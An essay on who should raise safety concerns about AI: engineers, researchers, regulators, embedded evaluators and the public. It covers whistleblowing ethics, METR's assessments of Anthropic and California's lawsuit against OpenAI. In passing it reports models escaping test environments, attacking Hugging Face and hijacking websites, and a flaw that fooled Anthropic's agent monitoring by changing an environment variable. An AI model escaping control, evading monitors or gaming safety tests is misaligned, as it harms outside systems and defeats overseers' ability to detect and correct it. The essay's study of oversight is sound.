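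The NSPE's current code would not have settled the matter either. Boisjoly's managers had overruled him in circumstances that endangered life, so the code would have required him to notify his employer or client and any other appropriate authority. His employer and NASA already knew, and it is hard to say who else would have been appropriate at that hour.

Davis's theory looks too demanding when applied to the evening before the Challenger launch. It implies that if approving the launch was seriously wrong, and Boisjoly's work on the seals contributed to it, he should have gone public however hopeless that seemed, yet few people would blame him for not doing so.

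The complicity theory explains Boisjoly's duty more easily after the disaster than before it. He gave his memos to the presidential commission investigating it, and his testimony contradicted his managers' account. Nothing he said could save the crew, so it is hard to explain his duty as one of preventing that harm. Under the complicity theory, he had a duty to speak because he still worked for Thiokol and his silence would have helped the company mislead the commission.

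Defenders of the standard theory think Davis misreads the case, because other crews were going to fly on the same boosters and Boisjoly's evidence could protect them. This seems right, so De George's theory can explain the testimony too. The real disagreement is over a lie that no longer endangers anyone, which Davis would still require the engineer to expose and De George would not.

Boisjoly's warning and the two OpenAI employees' emails before the attack on Hugging Face all reached people who could have acted on them. Whether employees in that position must go further, even if doing so harms them, is still an open question.

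### Admirable but optional

People would have admired Boisjoly if he had driven to a television station that evening, but it doesn't follow that they should blame him for going home. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond what duty requires. In *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, Boot (2022) asks whether whistleblowing is supererogatory, given that whistleblowers often face demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison.

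*How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct?* considers researchers who thought that reporting misconduct would be risky for them and achieve little. Reporting it then would be praiseworthy, but it could also do more harm than good. The paper cites a warning from the philosopher Christine Swanton about trying to be "virtuous beyond your strength". If the infrastructure engineer loses her job for leaking a log file that nobody outside the company can interpret, the danger remains and the company has lost the person who was reading the logs.

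Loyalty is another reason for restraint. Philosophers disagree about whether employment creates a duty of loyalty to the company or is simply an exchange of labour for money, but loyalty to colleagues is harder to dismiss. If the engineer reports the open network exception, the contractor may lose his job over an honest oversight. Her teammates may also stop telling her about their half-formed worries, which could make the next problem harder to find.

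She also promised to keep the company's information confidential, and took her salary on those terms. Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits*, a textbook chapter, treats confidentiality as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless something outweighs it. The chapter's tests for a danger include whether it is credible, clear, serious and imminent. The danger she sees may be serious and imminent, but her log file alone does not make it clear. The chapter also favors letting professionals use their discretion over requiring them to report.

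Philosophers who think whistleblowing can be a duty disagree about its source. George Brenkert derives it from a duty to prevent wrongdoing, which he thinks falls especially on people whose position lets them know what others don't. That could include the infrastructure engineer, even though monitoring models isn't her job.

Ceva and Bocchiola (2020), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, describe whistleblowing as a member of an organisation exposing corruption, fraud or other abuses of power within it. They have argued elsewhere that people who hold posts in an organisation owe one another an account of how they use their powers. On this view, reporting a misuse of power is an ordinary part of the job rather than an act of heroism. Other writers, thinking of cases such as Edward Snowden's leak of US intelligence documents, argue that a person may disclose secrets with the right intentions and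 in the public interest, but do not argue that anyone must.

The argument that speaking up is optional is much stronger for public disclosure than for a first report. Telling a manager about a strange log entry takes a few minutes, and in a well-run company it doesn't hurt the employee. If even that takes courage, the company should make reporting safer, because it can't rely on a duty that only unusually brave people will perform.

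The size of the sacrifice also varies. A senior AI researcher with savings and offers from rival companies can cope with being fired more easily than most engineers, while a junior colleague may need the job to keep her visa. The harm at stake matters too. It seems reasonable to excuse someone from risking her career to expose an inflated invoice, but much less reasonable to excuse her if her silence could lead to thousands of deaths.

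### Should researchers say in public what they say in private?

An engineer who finds an escaped model can report that fact. Many AI researchers have a less definite concern to disclose, their belief that the whole race to build more powerful AI is reckless.

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) argued that people who join AI companies to make AI safer should say publicly if they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They argued that these employees should also press their companies to promise not to punish staff for speaking, and tell the public if a company refuses. They wanted everyone else to praise those who speak and be "deeply skeptical" of those who join without speaking out.

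Bagiński and Buteau gave three reasons against staying silent. Silence keeps the danger from becoming common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else knows about it. Everyone who works inside an AI company faces its corrupting influence, which is almost certain to change them for the worse if they keep quiet. Quiet safety researchers also provide an excuse for people who join for other reasons, such as money.

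Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed in the discussion under *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. He didn't think a ban was politically realistic. He thought a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the company, which would reduce his influence over how it built its models. It might also lead senior managers to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers". He thought an internal memo, or frightening examples shared on the company's message channels, would do more good.

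Nanda also doubted that outsiders would learn much from employees speaking out. Famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton had already said that AI was dangerous, and a few more people saying so wouldn't end the disagreement among experts. He would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, had publicly asked the world to shut down every AI company, including their own.

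Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book calling for a worldwide halt, replied that politicians look to the companies for signs of whether the danger is real. If researchers keep quiet to protect their influence, politicians don't see those signs, and the researchers' prediction that politicians won't respond becomes a "self-fulfilling prophecy". He thought even a dozen respected people speaking inside one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. But he agreed that an honest attempt by a little-known researcher to change the company's culture was probably worth more than a public statement.

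The disagreement between Nanda and Soares resembles the one between De George and Davis. Nanda argued mainly from the results he expected, and under De George's theory a person who expects a disclosure to fail has no duty to make it. Soares disputed Nanda's prediction, but part of his argument was about complicity. He said that companies use their safety research to justify continuing, so the researchers who provide it help keep the race going. If he is right, a safety researcher may be contributing to the danger even when her work is excellent.

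Other participants had practical worries. One feared that calling for a pause too early would use up political support that might be needed later. Another thought that if public statements became the norm, researchers would face pressure to say things more extreme than they believed. A former OpenAI employee remembered the opposite pressure, a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly that in hindsight often had no concrete cause. One researcher who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable openly supported a worldwide moratorium, but stayed because rival companies would carry on regardless.

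Events in 2026 showed that some employees could speak and keep their jobs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, two of its senior researchers publicly supported parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of extinction and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it reliably do what people want. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

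Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that far more than 50 employees had also signed a public statement that July. This doesn't prove Nanda wrong, because they asked for something much milder, which was for the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so signing it did little to test whether staff could safely contradict their employers.

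A researcher can lose her influence even without campaigning in public, if three former OpenAI safety researchers are right about what happened to them. OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they replied that they had acted within the mandates of their jobs, and that Balesni had consulted his managers throughout.

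Nanda's argument is a good reason for a researcher not to make a public statement that she thinks will backfire, but it is less convincing when she is already speaking in public. Nanda said that researchers who give interviews generally need their company's permission and have to be careful about what they say. He admitted that someone who watched one of his own interviews and assumed he was speaking his mind fully might draw wrong conclusions. He thought this was a real drawback but one worth accepting.

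The NSPE's code is stricter, since it requires engineers to avoid statements "omitting a material fact". No code obliges an AI researcher to go on a podcast, but if she goes on one to explain how her team is making AI safe and privately thinks the company should stop, her listeners would surely want to know that.

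## The view that regulators and independent evaluators should speak

On this view, warning the public about dangerous AI should be the job of a regulator or a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. A researcher who says on a podcast that her company should stop may lose her job, and a company that calls its own product dangerous may lose customers. A food inspector usually loses nothing by closing a dirty restaurant, because the city pays her to do it. Companies and engineers would still have to hand over what they know.

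### Why outsiders should give the warning

An inspector's mandate requires her to report dangers, so she doesn't have to decide, as the infrastructure engineer in the invented case does, whether speaking up would be disloyal, heroic or pointless. If she finds a danger and keeps quiet, she has failed at her job, and it is clear who is to blame.

A regulator may also be able to make people answer questions. Suppose the website owner complains to a regulator with the power to demand documents. The regulator could order the company to hand over its logs, question the tester and the contractor, and ask for the evaluator's notes despite his confidentiality agreement. The company could question its own staff, but it wouldn't know about the website owner.

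Outsiders can compare companies too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk report for which METR sent a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The answers included information that the companies' public documents did not. In September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on METR's view of risks across the industry, which no company's safety team could have done with the same authority.

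Regulators and independent evaluators have no product to sell, so it is harder to suspect an official on a fixed salary of hiding bad news or exaggerating the danger.

A democratic argument also supports this view, although it favors regulators more than private evaluators. If AI development puts the public at risk, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Voters can eventually remove a government that decides badly, but they have no such power over a nonprofit evaluator like METR.

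### What public bodies can do now

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest formal powers. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An official scientific panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. But the Act mostly does not cover testing done before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear what the Office could do about an escape like the one in the invented case.

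The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 to study advanced models. The institute has experience testing them, but the government gave it no authority to demand access or stop a release, so it depends on companies agreeing to show it their models.

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not create a licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

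California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that law.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models remotely. That can show what a model is able to do, but not whether anyone at the company would notice it misbehaving. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually while working in its offices.

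The first was David Rein's attack on Anthropic's monitoring, carried out for METR in March 2026. One flaw he found involved an environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run. Changing it made Anthropic's system misclassify the activity of its own AI agents, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator testing the model remotely would have had little chance of finding it.

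METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, later worked inside OpenAI, where they first investigated the attack on Hugging Face and then tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate.

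Other industries have long had government inspectors on site. American law forbids slaughtering animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be a continuous presence at AI companies too, because the models and the controls on them change often. A company that can choose when to invite evaluators may pick a time when it expects a good result.

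Having evaluators on site every day may also encourage employees to mention worries they haven't raised with management, but it may equally make them careful about what they say in casual conversation. Evaluators who share an office with a safety team for a year may come to like the people they are judging. The paper suggests rotating evaluators or having colleagues outside the company review their findings. The drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and few people are qualified to do so.

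### When the company does not act

Anthropic fixed one monitoring bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it. METR's public report on the pilot described no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused to fix it. For future assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose tiered escalation, in which an evaluator takes an unresolved concern to people who are increasingly independent of the company's managers.

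She would first take her findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The company would make that person formally accountable for reviewing them, so the team under assessment couldn't quietly ignore them. But a senior employee may also want to play down bad news, or may lack the authority to insist on an expensive fix.

The evaluator could then go to an independent body such as the board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This helps only if the body really is independent and can make the company act. Someone also has to decide in advance how serious a concern must be to go to that body, and the paper leaves that question open.

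In exceptional cases, such as a possible crime or an imminent threat to safety, she would send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The developer and evaluator would agree beforehand on what would justify such a report and which body would receive it.

The paper recommends that companies adopt the safety officer and the oversight body now and add escalation to government later, because a company that volunteers to host evaluators may not agree to let them report it to the government. This makes the proposal weakest when a company is unwilling to act on evaluators' concerns. As a partial remedy, the paper would protect individual evaluators who blow the whistle from retaliation by the developer and by their own employer.

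Under this scheme, the evaluator in the invented case would have told the safety officer what he saw the earlier version of the model do, and the officer could have asked the tester whether the newer version had done anything similar. The earlier version's behaviour probably wouldn't have justified going to the government. If the evaluator's visit had ended, he might never have learned whether anyone acted on his report.

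### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If each model helps build the next one faster, people may have less time to check that each one is safe.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks. Its staff interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

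METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measure was an index combining scores from many tests. The index's growth had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

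Someone with only public information could have missed much of this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement) that public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that account.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), was less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. The public statement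 was more reassuring than the private one, though not false.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models had been low. METR also thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold for acceleration from automated R&D. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

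But readers can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since publishing information that speeds up AI development could make the danger worse. A company that only wanted to stay ahead of its rivals would also want that information removed, and readers can't tell which motive mattered more.

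METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than a report that hides its redactions, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement about evidence that, METR says, often had several plausible interpretations.

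Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a higher standard that September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. Otherwise a company could hire a friendly evaluator and publish a favourable verdict, and outsiders could not tell that the investigation was poor. Cotra accepts that protecting trade secrets makes complete openness impossible.

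Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena seems the natural next step for someone who takes the redactions seriously, because METR told the public that important evidence existed, and Congress can demand it without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state can also take an AI developer to court. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attacks on outside systems. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state also alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result, as the Los Angeles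 Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

The word "knowingly" makes this a more serious accusation than carelessness. To support it, the state would have to show what people at OpenAI knew before the attack. The emails in which two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring could be important evidence. If so, the state's case would rest partly on warnings engineers gave inside the company months earlier.

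OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and has said that the incident "temporarily slowed model development" and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI thereby accepts that something went badly wrong, and the statements may help show that it took the incident seriously afterwards. But they don't address the allegation that OpenAI knew beforehand that its safeguards were inadequate.

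A lawsuit can put executives under oath and make internal documents public, which no evaluator can do. But California sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, far too late to warn that company. Florida has tried to act earlier in the process. Lau and colleagues report that it asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

Legal action can also make evaluators' work harder. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. Charnock and colleagues worry that AI companies will see the same risk in evaluators' records and give evaluators less access. A developer that admits no outside evaluators creates fewer documents for a prosecutor to find, so companies that volunteer for scrutiny could end up worse off than those that refuse it.

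### Evaluators as guests

The main objection is that private evaluators see only what the developer lets them see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. It did neither, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid writing anything the company might veto.

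METR has been willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In May 2026 it said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access later that year, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship.

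That is reassuring about METR and Anthropic, but it doesn't help with a company that never invites outside evaluators. After Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators in September 2026, OpenAI matched the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the essay announcing Anthropic's commitment but made no similar promises, according to Lau and colleagues.

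The best reply is to make access compulsory. Illinois already requires an annual audit, and the EU's code of practice commits the companies that sign it to using qualified independent evaluators. Banks can't refuse access to their examiners. If AI evaluators had the same right of access, they would have less reason to worry about not being invited back.

### Whether outsiders know enough

An inspector with the right to enter an AI company may still not understand what she sees there. Cotra calls the science of how people might lose control of AI "nascent", and means that as a generous description. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of good behaviour because its training taught it to game such tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because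 most of those claims are too vague to verify.

The companies' own scientists face the same uncertainty, so it doesn't follow that the companies should speak instead. They do have more data and staff than outside evaluators. Embedded assessment gives outsiders some of that data, and money may help them hire more staff. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

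The public also has no easy way to tell a competent evaluator from a bad one, a problem California has tried to address. In September 2026 it enacted SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which sets up one for registering AI auditors. If auditors hired under the White House accord could lose their registration, they would have to worry about that as well as about losing the client.

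If Cotra is right, though, the state will struggle to specify what a certified evaluator must be able to do. It can check for conflicts of interest today, but a demanding test of technical competence may have to wait until scientists agree on what a good evaluation looks like.

### Secrecy and politics

Evaluators get access by promising confidentiality. The outside evaluator in the invented case kept quiet partly for this reason, and a public official may be under similar restrictions. Companies have reason to be cautious, since attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a regulator or evaluator that learns of a danger and can't disclose it makes the public no safer unless it can make the company act. Even announcing that a review took place could do harm if people assume the company passed.

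Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact sensitive information but not findings that merely make them look bad. Evaluators would keep control of the text and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would also have to say whether any redactions affected their conclusions, as METR did in November.

Public bodies may also have to give warnings that politicians don't want. President Trump had called warnings about AI safety a hoax, and said in September 2026 that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth" of the AI industry. That month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing frontier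 models. An official who found something alarming under that framework would be working under rules the public couldn't read.

Politics can also make an official too eager to speak. California elects its attorney general, and suing a famous company can win an official attention. Bonta has no stake in OpenAI's sales, but he may still care how the case looks.

Defenders of this view can reply that no single government has to be trustworthy if several are watching. Florida and California usually have very different politics, yet both acted against OpenAI. The European Union can fine a company without US permission, and METR doesn't depend on votes at all. This works less well when only one of them has the evidence. If federal testers find a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model and say nothing, California's Attorney General may not know to ask about it.

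## The view that everyone shares the duty, in different measure

On this view, everyone has some responsibility for raising safety concerns about AI, but a person with little knowledge or influence has to do much less than the head of an AI company. Someone who runs a website or has read a company's safety policy, for example, may give a useful lead to an attorney general who doesn't know what to ask. Developers, engineers and regulators keep all the duties of their roles.

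### Responsibility without blame

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) used sweatshops to explain the best-known theory of this kind, asking what shoppers in rich countries owe to the people who sew their clothes. Most of those workers are women, some only 13 or 14 years old, and they typically work 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons.

Young agrees that courts should punish factory owners who break the law. But an owner can say that he has to keep wages down or lose his orders to a cheaper factory, and the exporter who places the orders is under similar pressure from the big brands. Orders from the American retailer J.C. Penney, for example, passed through an importer, a Philippine exporter and a Philippine contractor before they reached the factories and the people who sewed at home. Young thinks that if one factory closes, two more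 will probably open elsewhere.

Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. It holds responsible those who knowingly and voluntarily caused a harm, which implies that no one else is. She wants to add a "social connection model", under which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. They can do this only by acting together, because one shopper who stops buying a brand won't change how its factories run.

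Someone who pays for a chatbot helps fund the next model, much as a shopper helps fund the next order of shirts. AI companies also resemble the factory owners when they say they can't slow down because their rivals won't. If the model in the invented case escaped because the company rushed a test, the company's subscribers aren't to blame, but on Young's account they should join others to try to change the conditions that reward rushing. They could perhaps support a law that applies to every developer. Young notes that legal minimum standards protect decent employers from less scrupulous competitors, and a safety law could do the same for a careful AI company.

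Some people have to do more than others. In a later book, Young tied what each person should do to their power, privilege, interest and collective ability, as Gunnemyr (2020) lists them in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*. A chief executive has power over how a company tests its models, and an investor who has grown rich from AI has privilege. People whom an accident could hurt have an interest in preventing it. Members of a union or professional society have collective ability because they already have a way to act together. Each person can also choose how to help. Gunnemyr compares this to a parent's responsibility to see that a child learns to swim, where the parent decides how and when.

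Young designed her model for injustice in which social processes put large groups of people under systematic threat of domination or deprivation. Whether AI development fits that description depends on what one already believes about it. Someone who thinks a few companies are exposing everyone to a serious risk without their consent could reasonably call that domination. People who think the products are useful and the risk acceptable would disagree, and could accept Young's whole theory without concluding that they had to do anything about AI.

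Gunnemyr objects that participating in a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a responsibility to change it. Suppose some people could greatly reduce child prostitution but have no part in it and gain nothing from it. They may still have a responsibility to act, yet Young's model would exempt them. Gunnemyr suggests that participation only seems to matter because most participants also meet some other condition, such as having caused the injustice, having benefited from it or being able to do something about it.

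This seems right for AI too. A retired security expert who has never used a chatbot may be able to recognise an attack by an escaped model. A clerk whose employer makes her use a chatbot takes part in the industry but can do very little to change it. What each of them knows and can do is a better guide to their duty than whether they are a customer.

### Who depends on whom

In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin thinks we owe more than we usually suppose to people to whom we have made no promises, because our choices can hurt them too. The blog post *The Vulnerability Principle* explains that, for Goodin, a person's responsibility to protect others depends on how vulnerable they are to that person's choices. If a passenger stops breathing on a plane, for example, a nurse on board has a stronger duty to help than a philosopher who can't perform resuscitation.

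In the invented case, the website owner depends on the developer, which can stop the model, and on the engineer, who has seen the model reach the internet. Goodin's argument therefore supports a moral duty to warn the owner, even though he never bought anything from the company.

Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, also considers how to divide responsibility among people who could have prevented a harm. He imagines a mother who neglects her child until it dies. The father could have used his visiting rights, a public health visitor should have called at the house, and the neighbours could have reported what they saw. Goodin gives the mother the most responsibility, then the father, the health visitor and the neighbours, in that order.

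The neighbours had probably seen more than the health visitor would have noticed on a short visit. Goodin still holds the health visitor more responsible, because detecting neglect was part of her job. By the same reasoning, the safety tester is more responsible than the infrastructure engineer, even though the engineer has better evidence. Goodin also thinks people deserve less blame if it was unclear that a task was theirs, which would reduce the engineer's blame.

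If two lifeguards are equally close to a drowning swimmer and neither goes in, Goodin would hold each fully to blame. So giving the public some responsibility for AI safety doesn't reduce the company's, although people may in practice do less when they know others could act.

### The Kew Gardens principles

The Kew Gardens principles, a test from business ethics, help to show what particular people should do. They are named after the part of New York where a man murdered Kitty Genovese in 1964. The press reported that 38 people had watched and done nothing, but *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (2007) used transcripts of the murderer's trial to argue that the evidence doesn't support this story. The principles can be sound even if the story is false.

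John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann proposed the principles in 1972, in a book about the ethics of university investments. They wanted to know when people ought to help with a harm they didn't cause. They looked at how serious the need is, how close a person is to it, what she can do, and whether she is the last resort, meaning that nobody else is likely to help. Being close mostly means knowing about the danger, or being in a position where she ought to know.

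All five people in the hypothetical case face the same situation. A model may have entered a stranger's computer system and may still be active, so somebody should find out quickly. But they differ in what they know, what they can do, and whether anyone else could do it for them.

The infrastructure engineer is close to the danger because she has seen the log entries. She can report them in a few minutes and save a copy in case the system overwrites them. She can't be sure that anyone else has read them. She should therefore report them straight away and ask again if nobody replies.

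The safety tester has only one odd answer to go on, but is better able to understand what it means and to get the test stopped. Someone who didn't know what was in the training data might have thought the answer was normal. The tester should write up the answer and ask for the test to stop until someone has explained it.

The contractor doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, so he is further from the danger than the engineer. But he may be the only person who remembers the open exception, and he could report it to the company in one short message. He also made the opening himself, which is a simpler reason to act.

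The outside evaluator is even further from the problem, since he saw an earlier version of the model and has no sign that the current one has escaped. For now, it is probably enough for him to tell the company's safety staff what he saw, which his confidentiality agreement allows. If he later hears about an incident, he should ask whether anyone has looked at his findings, and consider going to a public authority if the company ignores him.

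The website owner understands the least about what happened, but only he can report what is in his records, because nobody at the company knows they exist. He can't trace an address he doesn't recognise, but he can keep the records and send them to his hosting company or to the state, which accepts reports from the public.

A sixth person who has heard nothing about the incident would have no duty under the Kew Gardens principles, but under Young's model that person might still share a responsibility to change the conditions that led to it. The Kew Gardens principles work best for an emergency that particular people have noticed, and Young's model for a process that continues for years.

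### What people can do from outside

People with no inside knowledge can still compare what companies have promised with what they do. They can report incidents that affect them, such as strange traffic on a website. They can also write to their representatives, whose questions a company is much more likely to answer than those of an ordinary user. In September 2026 the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman with questions about new evidence that the company's agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate their operations.

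Public information can be enough to start an official inquiry. In August 2026, a group of State Attorneys General (2026) told OpenAI that "facts already in the public record" suggested it might have broken state and federal law. They asked the company to preserve its internal documents, which could help them find out whether it had.

People can also support or oppose new rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, later backed laws with stronger requirements in New York and Illinois. The company then asked California to strengthen SB 53 while Congress remained deadlocked and the Trump administration was trying to stop states from acting alone. Voters have a reason to say what they think of state laws, whether they believe the laws would make AI safer or would mainly protect large companies from competition.

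### The Midas Project's case against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, showed in September 2026 how much an outsider can find by reading. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year.

In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the safety framework that SB 53 requires. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would place the model in a tier from one to three for each kind of risk, and the tier would determine its precautions.

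OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models, which are the company's reports on their abilities and safety tests, didn't mention the tiers or include sections corresponding to the four categories.

OpenAI had tested the models under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the framework doesn't include an assessment for loss of control. This omission was surprising because OpenAI had disclosed only two months earlier that its models had broken out of a test environment.

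OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI may mean that it does its safety work under the Preparedness Framework and wrote the newer document to describe that work to regulators, but that would not explain the missing tiers.

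Anyone can check the central point of the allegation by looking for the tiers in the published documents. Outsiders can't tell from those documents whether OpenAI's staff assigned tiers privately, or whether the models were dangerous. If the state went to court, a judge would have to decide whether the omission broke the law.

In February, the Midas Project made an allegation that was harder for outsiders to judge, that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work by itself over long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's reply relied partly on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and rejected the idea that OpenAI's criteria were unclear, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous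 to me". Outsiders can dispute what a policy means, but they can't easily challenge a company's experts about unreleased test results.

Most people don't have time to compare system cards with safety frameworks. A realistic way for them to help may be to support a group that does, or to ask a representative what the state intends to do about the group's findings.

### Worry and evidence

Many people who worry about AI have nothing so definite to report. Opinion polls can measure how common the worry is, but they aren't evidence of what a particular model has done, and their results depend on the question. When asked whether AI is developing too fast, people judge its pace. But someone asked whether they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival may say yes even if they think this very unlikely, because even a small chance of it is frightening.

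A worry can still be a good reason to write to a representative, since governments ought to know what risks people are willing to accept, but it isn't a good reason to accuse a company of hiding an escaped model. By contrast, the website owner's record of automated requests is evidence even if he has never worried about AI and assumes the requests came from a faulty search engine.

### Whether the public can judge technical risk

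Critics can object that ordinary people don't know enough to raise useful concerns about AI. Most people couldn't judge whether OpenAI was right to rate Astra "critical". If thousands of people reported every strange chatbot answer, they could bury the few reports that mattered.

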